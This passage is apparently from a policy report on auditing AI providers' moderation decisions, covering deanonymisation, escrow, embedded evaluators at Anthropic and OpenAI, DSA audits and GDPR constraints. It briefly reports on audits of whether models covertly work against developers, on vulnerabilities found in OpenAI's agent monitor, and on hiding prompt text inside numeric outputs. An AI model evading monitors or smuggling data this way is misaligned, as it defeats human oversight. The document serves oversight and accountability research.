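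Those traits don't name anyone, but other clues can. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), a model searched 1,916 anonymised ChatGPT sessions and picked out 30 conversations that might reveal something private. An AI agent then correctly named one of the users. The user's location and affiliation gave the agent a broad set of candidates, and their role and research topic narrowed it to a specific group. References to publications narrowed that group to a few people, and only one of them had a public career history that matched events mentioned in the chats. The logs came from at most 12 people in the researchers' own group, so this case shows that such identification is possible but not how often it would succeed.

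Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested larger groups in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their agent had full internet access and identified, with high precision, users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a set of interviews with professionals about using AI. This matched work that would take a human investigator hours. To search large databases, their software extracts clues about each person, finds profiles with a similar meaning, and has a model compare the best candidates.

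Even careful redaction can leave clues to a user's identity, such as the language they write in. For its tests on real conversations, *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) removed file paths, web addresses and mentions of users' GitHub accounts. It also left out non-English conversations where they were so rare that the language alone could identify the user. An auditor could translate such conversations before review, but the translation might lose the wording that triggered the classifier.

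These results don't mean that reviewers would identify most people in an audit sample. A random sample usually contains one or two records per person, which offer fewer clues than a long history, and reviewers without internet access can't run a search agent. The risk would be much greater if someone took the records out of the room or published them, so de-identification should supplement the access controls, not replace them.

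### Objections to escrow

Escrow creates an archive that zero data retention would avoid. A court or government could order the key-holders to open records for a purpose the users never expected.

A promise to delete is also conditional, because a court can override it. In May 2025, in the copyright case, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI says the order covered chats that users had chosen to delete, and that the company later restored users' control. A similar order could stop key-holders from destroying their keys at the end of an audit. A short retention period would limit how much the archive contained when such an order arrived.

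Splitting the key among five holders, so that any three can use it together, reduces the risk of corruption. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Requiring all five would reduce it to 0.001%, but any one of them could then block the audit. If each had an independent 10% chance of refusing or losing their share, the audit would fail 41% of the time.

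However, many holders could be compromised at once. One court order could cover all the holders in a country, and a flaw in shared software could expose every share. Dishonest holders could also open records secretly if they had the encrypted files. The provider or customer should therefore store the files separately and release only those on the public list. Choosing holders in several countries would make it harder for one government to compel enough of them.

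Stored records may last longer than the encryption that protects them. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that the two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

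An escrow system should use those standards from the start, because re-encrypting the archive later would not protect copies already stolen. The threshold method described above is not one of those standards, so the designers would need to replace it. Whoever stores the encrypted records should delete them as well as the keys, because an attacker who could break the encryption wouldn't need the keys.

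## What do trusted auditors see, and what have they found?

The oldest way to check confidential records is to let in an outsider whom both sides trust. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, reads what they need, and publishes conclusions without the records. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought outside evaluators into their offices in 2026, and European law already required yearly audits of the largest social media platforms. But no published work yet shows an evaluator inside an AI company comparing a sample of moderation decisions with the user requests that prompted them.

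### METR's work at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

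Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who have legal authority to work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because METR has only Anthropic's permission.

Employee-like access also doesn't necessarily let METR read users' conversations. To audit moderation decisions, its staff would presumably have to join the small group of approved reviewers who can open retained traffic.

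The auditors' first large study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not its moderation decisions. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. It therefore worked from documents, totals and interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or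 3 times.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

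A moderation audit should need fewer redactions because its main result is a few counts, which wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. The provider might still object to publishing its recall for biological weapons, since attackers could use the figure to estimate their chances of getting past moderation. The parties should agree which totals the auditor may publish before anyone knows the results.

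METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

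Similarly, a moderation auditor with access to the private calculation behind a published false-positive rate could find out which of Anthropic's two definitions of a false positive it used and what the rate would have been under the other.

Some reports have been redacted less heavily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Except where the report notes otherwise, no company withheld anything important to METR's conclusions.

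### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside teams have run their own tests on early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. One of these, SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, measured both wrong denials and wrong allowances, but it used requests written for the test.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of what they may receive: saved versions of models from training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. Each organisation gets what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use.

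| Assessor | Question | Material it may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Would models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | The model's internal computations |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Samples of saved models, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records |
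| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation? | A few models, transcripts from training and testing, and safety documents |

Customers' conversations aren't on these lists, but some may be in the training data, because OpenAI trains on chats from consumers who haven't opted out. An assessor could therefore see a private chat without having the classifier's verdict or the policy needed to judge it.

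Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and it will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The same disclosure would be valuable in a moderation audit, because readers would know to distrust the error rate if the auditor had asked for a random sample of denials and received a selection chosen by the provider.

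Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under this rule, if an engineer told an auditor that a cheaper classifier takes over at busy hours, the auditor could publish that only after finding the switch in the logs or getting OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, the auditor could still publish the refusal.

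Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to that of employees.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Like a safety classifier, the monitor has to flag harmful behaviour among a great deal of ordinary activity. But it watches OpenAI's own agents, so testing it didn't require access to customers' requests.

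Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone can clearly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody has settled how to measure. Moderation is easier to measure. For example, Anthropic's statement that a classifier blocks a particular technique in over 99% of cases is precise enough to check, if the auditor can see the cases or generate new ones.

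Staff time isn't the main obstacle either. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on each of 900 denials, the work would take 150 hours, or about a week and a half for a team the size of METR's at Anthropic. Reading 30,000 allowed requests once, at a minute each, would take the same team about five weeks, but such a team doesn't have permission to read them.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

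Auditors of social media have much firmer rights. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The companies must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and the auditor must keep confidential information secret. An auditor can therefore ask for the removed posts themselves, within the limits of data protection law, which the next section covers.

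The first reports came out in late 2024, many of them from large accounting firms such as EY and KPMG. The auditor's opinion on compliance is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The European Commission's rules for these audits require "reasonable" assurance, the high but not absolute level that financial auditors give on a company's accounts.

Article 15 deals most directly with whether decisions were right. It requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by official EU language. The Act itself gives no formula for either figure. Suppose the provider in the worked example counted a denial as an error only when a user won an appeal. With 1,050 successful appeals out of 30,000 denials, it would report an error rate of 3.5%, although 70% of its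 denials were wrong. An auditor could check every appeal record, repeat the division and confirm the 3.5%. To discover the 70%, the auditor would need reviewers to label a random sample of denials.

A platform whose classifier performs badly can therefore still pass a compliance audit, if its legal duty is to report a figure and it reported that figure as described. Article 14 goes further by requiring platforms to apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. An auditor would need to read moderation decisions to test that duty properly, but might instead check that moderators receive training and that managers review their work.

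Outsiders can check part of the record without reading any posts. The DSA requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons, stripped of personal data, for their moderation decisions to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies.

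AI providers could publish a similar database of denials and reroutes, listing the time, policy area and classifier version of each. It would help outsiders find gaps in the record, but they couldn't use it to judge whether a decision was right. It would also omit requests that the provider wrongly allowed.

Article 40 separately lets a national regulator approve researchers to receive a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Article 40 also covers publicly accessible data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120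 million partly for failing to give researchers access to it.

Under this system the regulator decides who is trustworthy enough to see the data, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI the company decides. European lawmakers could extend the approach to AI services, but that would expose more private information, because many social media posts were public before a moderator removed them, while chatbot conversations are usually private.

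### Sending the auditor's code to the data

With *remote querying*, an auditor's program goes to the data and only approved results come back. The nonprofit OpenMined develops open-source software called PySyft for this purpose. A moderation audit could use it as follows:

1. The provider loads its decision log onto a server that it controls. It also makes a mock log with the same columns and invented entries.
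2. The auditor writes a program and tests it on the mock log.
3. The auditor submits the program, and the provider checks that its results would reveal only what the parties have agreed to release.
4. The program runs on the real log.
5. The auditor receives the result, such as the number of denials in each policy area and language.

The provider's check in the third step has to be thorough, because a program can hide text in a harmless-looking number. An average given to 15 digits can carry about six characters of a user's prompt. Rounding it to a whole percentage reduces that to less than one character.

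Remote querying suits questions that a program can answer from the log. An auditor could find out whether the classifier blocks medical questions more often in Polish than in English, or whether denials jumped after an update. But nobody reads the requests, so the auditor would need labels from another source to tell which denials were wrong. The program could get them from a judge model, which has the weaknesses described earlier. The auditor also has to trust that the provider loaded the real log and ran the submitted program. Commitments made at the time of each decision would help verify the log, and a secure enclave would help verify that the right program ran.

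OpenMined has tested its software with several companies. In 2022, Twitter announced a partnership with OpenMined to explore how outsiders could reproduce Twitter's internal research on algorithms without seeing users' data. Later that year, Elon Musk bought Twitter and dismissed its machine learning ethics team, which shows how much a voluntary arrangement depends on who runs the company.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two later projects. The first was part of the Christchurch Call, an initiative that governments and technology companies began after the 2019 attacks on two New Zealand mosques. Outside researchers used PySyft to study the recommendation algorithms of the video platform Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn. This is the closest of OpenMined's projects to a moderation audit, because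 the private data came from real services. However, the researchers studied what the platforms recommended, not whether a moderation decision was correct.

Like Schnabl and colleagues' enclave prototype, the second project, with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), dealt with testing a model when the evaluator won't share the questions and the developer won't share the model. It didn't involve users' conversations.

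### How much assurance can an audit give?

An auditor who has read only a company's summary and one who has spent months with its records can both call their work independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not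 yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

In the earlier example, an auditor at a low level, who accepted the provider's log as complete, would miss the 15,000 wrong denials that the software filed as technical errors. To find them, the auditor would have to examine other records, such as the error log and the billing system, and ask engineers how the software labels a block.

Auditors inside a company can also discover things that no log records. An auditor who read design documents and interviewed the people who built the safeguards could have learned directly that Claude Fable 5's answers were being secretly weakened. This is the best argument for using trusted auditors even where enclaves or proofs can check the recorded decisions.

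Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Moderation needs this rule because classifiers can change between audits. Anthropic rewrote the rules of its biology classifier in August 2026, so an error rate measured in July would have been out of date within weeks. A yearly audit could describe a classifier that the provider had already replaced several times. The paper recommends occasional deep reviews, automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly, and a new review after a major release or serious incident.

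It suggests that if material is too sensitive to share widely, a few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or AI systems could summarise it for them. The first option would suit a sample of private conversations. Summaries seem riskier because they can omit the phrase that made a request harmful, and the auditor couldn't tell.

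### Who pays the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, without either of them having to lie. In the earlier sample of 900 denials, precision was 25% or 40% depending on how the auditor counted the uncertain cases. A provider that knew different auditors' habits would have good reason to hire one who would report 40%.

Under the DSA, the company still pays its auditor, but the law tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. The auditor must not have provided other services related to the matters under audit in the year before the audit, and must agree not to provide them in the year after. Nobody may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result.

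Brundage and colleagues propose similar cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every provider and assign the auditors itself.

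The paper's most ambitious remedy is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. It would be a nonprofit whose standards the government approves, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might, for example, ask a second team to relabel 100 of the 900 denials without seeing the first team's labels. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations would gain work if auditing became routine, but accreditation would also constrain them.

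METR avoids the payment problem by taking no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It still depends on companies for access and free use of their models, and it acknowledged in the Anthropic assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic had also offered a job to one member of the assessment team, as Bot Mutiny notes. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

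Goodfire is less clearly independent of OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and argues that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. An auditor that the provider might soon own would be a poor choice to judge users' complaints against that provider, though the arrangement may be harmless for research on what happens inside a model.

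Anthropic has its own criteria for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also aims to publish a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, by December 15, 2026.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement, part of its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an independent third party must check each year whether the developer has complied with the Act, and must assess its internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety and must follow generally accepted auditing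 standards. AI safety auditing has few settled standards, so auditors will have to work out what this last requirement means in practice.

The auditor's access looks broad. According to WSGR Data Advisor, developers must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they have published. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The penalty for violating the Act is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

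The full report may stay with the developer. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy, although developers must keep one while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Under the DSA, by contrast, a platform that removes confidential passages from its published audit report must still send regulators the complete version.

Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. Whether this shift extends to individual moderation decisions depends on the scope of the audit, which law firms describe slightly differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to compliance with the Act's framework requirements, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to model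 risks and mitigations. The framework is the safety plan that each large developer must publish. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the plan's subjects as catastrophic risks, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the internal use of models.

Suppose a developer's framework relies on a classifier to block help with biological weapons. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the classifier works, and might argue that answering this requires a sample of real decisions. The developer could answer that test results are enough, or that other laws prevent it from sharing customers' requests. None of these summaries mentions a duty to sample decisions or publish an error rate.

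Auditors are even less likely to examine wrong denials. A pharmacist who can't get an answer about botulism antitoxin has a legitimate complaint, but the block is not a catastrophic risk. A developer that blocked every question about biology might therefore still pass the audit.

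## What do European and British law allow?

No European or British law forbids an outside audit of an AI model's moderation decisions, but lawmakers didn't write the relevant laws with one in mind. The main constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which Britain kept in a modified form after leaving the EU. It governs the processing of *personal data*, which is any information about a person who is identified or could be. Storing, analysing and deleting data all count as processing, even if only software does the work. A provider that makes a zero-knowledge proof about a prompt, or sends the prompt to an enclave, is therefore processing the user's data again.

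### Is a commitment or a redacted prompt personal data?

The leading case is EDPS v SRB. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency responsible for failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, that the Board hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data.

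The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling, which found that a personal opinion always relates to the person who holds it, so the comments were information about the people who wrote them. But pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for every recipient, because the pseudonyms may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them at the time, so the Board had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters.

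The Court was interpreting a regulation that binds EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same words. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, since it came after Britain left the EU, but they may take it into account.

A commitment is personal data for a provider that still has the prompt and the account details. It probably isn't personal data for an auditor who receives only the commitment, a proof and the decision, because the auditor has no realistic way to identify the user. That could change if the log entry also contains an account number, or if it contains a plain hash of a short prompt instead of a commitment.

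Whether encrypted records count as personal data depends on who can get the key. In Breyer, a 2016 case about the internet addresses of a website's visitors, the Court held that data can be personal if the holder has legal means of getting the missing information from someone else. An auditor with a right to open 900 sampled records has such means for those 900. The unopened records are harder to classify, because the key-holders could open them only by breaking their agreement. A law against doing so would strengthen the case that they are not personal data, since Breyer treats a method as unlikely to be used if the law prohibits it.

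Auditors should treat redacted prompts as personal data. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that this classification depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. AI agents have already identified some writers of redacted chats, and even reviewers without internet access might recognise someone.

Even if the auditor can't identify anyone, the provider should tell users in its privacy notice that outside auditors may receive their data. A provider that adds this only after collecting the prompts may already have broken the same rule as the Board.

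### A proposal to narrow the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposed *entity-relative* test, information would not be personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. The change would have given auditors who hold only redacted records a firmer legal position.

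In a joint statement, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, which they said went beyond the Court's case law (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also opposed letting the Commission decide which pseudonymised data no longer counts as personal, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

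The member states took their side, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of May 21 deleted the new test. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. An earlier Council working paper had proposed a new Article 29a, which would list what to consider when deciding whether someone is identifiable and would ask the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymisation. Auditors could eventually learn from such an opinion how much redaction is enough. As of late October, the European Parliament had not agreed its own position, so the old definition, as the Court interprets it, was still in force.

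### What legal ground would an audit have?

The GDPR requires the provider and the auditor each to have a *lawful basis* for any processing. The most secure basis is a legal obligation, which very large social media platforms have because the Digital Services Act requires them to undergo audits. The obligation must come from EU or member state law, so the Illinois audit requirement wouldn't count.

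A voluntary audit would most likely rely on *legitimate interests*. The provider or auditor must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that users' interests don't outweigh it. Checking whether a safety system works is a strong interest. Need is harder to show, because reading prompts isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would answer the same question. If a proof or an enclave can establish faithful execution, the auditor shouldn't read prompts for that purpose. Reading 900 denials to estimate precision seems easy to defend, since nobody has a reliable way to estimate it without human reviewers. Reading 150,000 allowed requests, nearly all of them harmless, to estimate roughly how many were wrongly allowed would be much harder to defend.

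The GDPR's *data minimisation* rule also implies that an auditor should start with the log's totals, use software to choose the cases, and open only as many records as the estimate needs. Employee-like access to a provider's systems fits this rule badly unless the provider limits which conversations the auditor can open.

Users can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Objections could bias the audit sample as asking for consent would, though probably less, because few people are likely to object. Consent at sign-up would avoid the bias, but it would often be invalid, because people must be able to refuse without losing the service and to withdraw consent later.

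Under *purpose limitation*, a provider that collected a prompt to answer it can reuse it only for a compatible purpose, unless the user consents or a law provides for the new use. The GDPR treats statistics as compatible if there are suitable safeguards. An audit that publishes an error rate could qualify because its result is an aggregate figure. The GDPR's explanation of statistical purposes excludes results that support decisions about particular people, so an audit that restores a wrongly suspended account probably couldn't qualify. The parties should therefore keep the random sample separate from appeals, where the user can ask the auditor to read the conversation.

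When a business customer such as a hospital sends prompts through the API, the provider usually acts as the customer's *processor*, which may use the data only on the customer's instructions. Auditing the provider's own classifier is a different use, so the provider would need the customer's agreement even if the audit ran in an enclave and no person read the prompts. The provider could include that agreement in its standard contract so that the audit sample didn't depend on which customers volunteered.

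### Health questions and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or certain other characteristics, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests isn't among them. This matters for moderation audits because biology classifiers wrongly block some people who ask about their own symptoms.

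Providers can't easily remove the sensitive records first, because a program that searched a log of conversations for health questions would itself be processing them. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects a mixed set of data without being able to separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A log of conversations is likely to contain thousands of sensitive items.

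Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and it works for appeals. For random samples, the most promising exception covers statistics, but it applies only if EU or national law provides for it. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, allows statistical work on sensitive data without consent if the work is necessary and the interest in it substantially outweighs the person's interest in preventing it. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a similar condition, which requires the work to be in the public interest. Neither law mentions audits of AI systems, so a provider relying on either would be testing a new argument. It would also need to check the law in each country with users in the sample.

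A short statutory provision could settle this by permitting the use of sensitive data in moderation audits and setting the safeguards. The Digital Omnibus would have been an obvious place for it, but the sensitive-data changes White describes concern biometric verification and AI training.

### Is the auditor a processor or a controller?

A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data and carries most of the legal duties. Providers might prefer to make the auditor their processor, because the auditor would then need no lawful basis of its own. But a processor has to follow the controller's instructions, and an auditor isn't independent if the provider chooses which records it checks.

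The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors discuss an accounting firm that audits a client's books. If the firm decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep them, in line with the laws on auditing, it is a controller. If no law sets its duties and the client gives very detailed instructions, it is a processor. A moderation auditor who draws the sample and decides how to label it would therefore probably be a controller. Under the escrow protocol, the key-holders and the auditor might be joint controllers, because they jointly decide which records to open. If so, they would need to agree on who answers users' complaints.

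A controller that gets personal data from someone other than the people it describes normally has to notify those people. An exception applies when this would take disproportionate effort, particularly for statistics, and it should help an auditor who has only redacted records and no addresses. The GDPR also doesn't require an auditor to find out who wrote a redacted prompt just to notify them.

Sending personal data outside the EU requires extra safeguards unless the European Commission has approved the destination's privacy laws, and letting someone outside the EU view the data remotely counts as sending it. Reviewers should therefore open European records in Europe if they can, even if the escrow key-holders are in several countries.

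The provider would almost certainly have to write a *data protection impact assessment* before starting, as would the auditor if it is also a controller. The GDPR requires one for processing that is likely to be high-risk, including large-scale use of sensitive data. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If the risk remains high despite those measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Using an enclave or a sealed review room would strengthen the case for the audit, and the authority's advice could give a cautious provider some reassurance.

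### Erasure requests and a complete log

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, but an auditor needs a log whose entries are never deleted. Commitments can largely meet both requirements. When a user validly asks for erasure, the provider deletes the prompt, the account details and the random secret, but leaves the commitment in the public log. Nobody can then link the commitment to the prompt. The log still records that a decision was made, and its Merkle root doesn't change.

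France's data protection authority recommended commitments for a similar reason in its 2018 guidance on blockchains, which also can't delete old entries. The method fails if the provider puts readable details in the public log. An entry such as "biology, denied, account 48213" would still be about the user after the prompt was deleted.

Erased records leave gaps in the sample, as other missing records do. If users had erased 2% of the denials, the range for precision would be about two percentage points wide, which is less than the sampling error. The larger risk is that a provider could delete its worst mistakes and claim that users had asked for it. The auditor should compare how often denials and allowed requests were erased. If the figures were 14% and 2%, the auditor should ask for proof that users requested the erasures. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since people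 are probably more likely to delete embarrassing questions.

The GDPR allows a controller to refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair statistical work, or if the data are needed for legal claims. A provider could use the statistics exception for the records already in a sample while reviewers finish reading them. The provider would struggle to justify keeping all 10 million records in case an auditor selects them.

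The GDPR also requires controllers to delete personal data once they no longer need it, even if nobody requests deletion. A provider that relies on zero-knowledge proofs therefore can't keep every input indefinitely in case someone asks for a proof.

### Are conversations with an AI model confidential communications?

Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, nobody but the users may listen to, store or monitor a communication without the users' consent, unless national law authorises it. Since December 2020 this rule has covered messaging apps and web-based email as well as telephone calls. A legitimate interest under the GDPR isn't enough to justify monitoring or storing communications on these services.

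An ordinary chat with an AI model probably falls outside the rule. EU telecoms law defines the services the rule covers as ones that let a finite number of *persons* exchange information, and a model isn't a person. The user is arguably communicating with the company behind the model, since, according to the law's introduction, exchanges with companies can count when a human is involved on one side. Even then, the company would be the intended recipient rather than an eavesdropper, though the auditor might still be an outsider to the conversation.

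The rule is more likely to apply when a model works inside a messaging service. If someone asks an assistant to summarise a group chat, the input contains other people's private messages. Those people haven't agreed to an audit, and the user can't consent for them. An auditor of such a service should exclude these messages or use a method that never shows them to a person.

The Directive also requires consent before anyone reads information stored on a user's device, unless reading it is necessary for a service the user asked for. This rule, which is the reason for cookie banners, would apply to an app that automatically sent users' signed receipts to an auditor, so the app should ask first.

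A temporary exception to the confidentiality rule lets providers voluntarily look for child sexual abuse in messages. The previous exception expired on April 3, 2026, after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (*Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). The EU adopted a new one in July. It lasts until April 3, 2028, and negotiators had scheduled further talks on a permanent law for December 8 (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). The Parliament wants that law to limit searches to specific users and known images, while at least nine governments want providers to be free to also look for new images and for adults grooming children. The temporary exception does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime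 until 2028*, 2026).

The exception's conditions show how privacy rules can make an error rate hard to verify. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) requires providers to publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology they use. A person must confirm new material before the provider reports it to the police, which produces something like a reference label. But the provider must immediately delete messages in which it finds nothing suspicious, so no auditor could later estimate how much abuse the scanner missed. The provider may keep suspected material for up to 12 months, but only for listed purposes, which include reporting a crime and handling the user's complaint but not an outside audit.

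The software that scans text must also be unable to deduce what a message is about and may only detect patterns that suggest abuse. A language model that reads the whole conversation and applies a written policy would be hard to fit within that limit, even if it ran in an enclave. AI providers whose chats fall outside the ePrivacy Directive don't need the exception, but they must comply with the GDPR.

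### What can the Commission demand under the AI Act?

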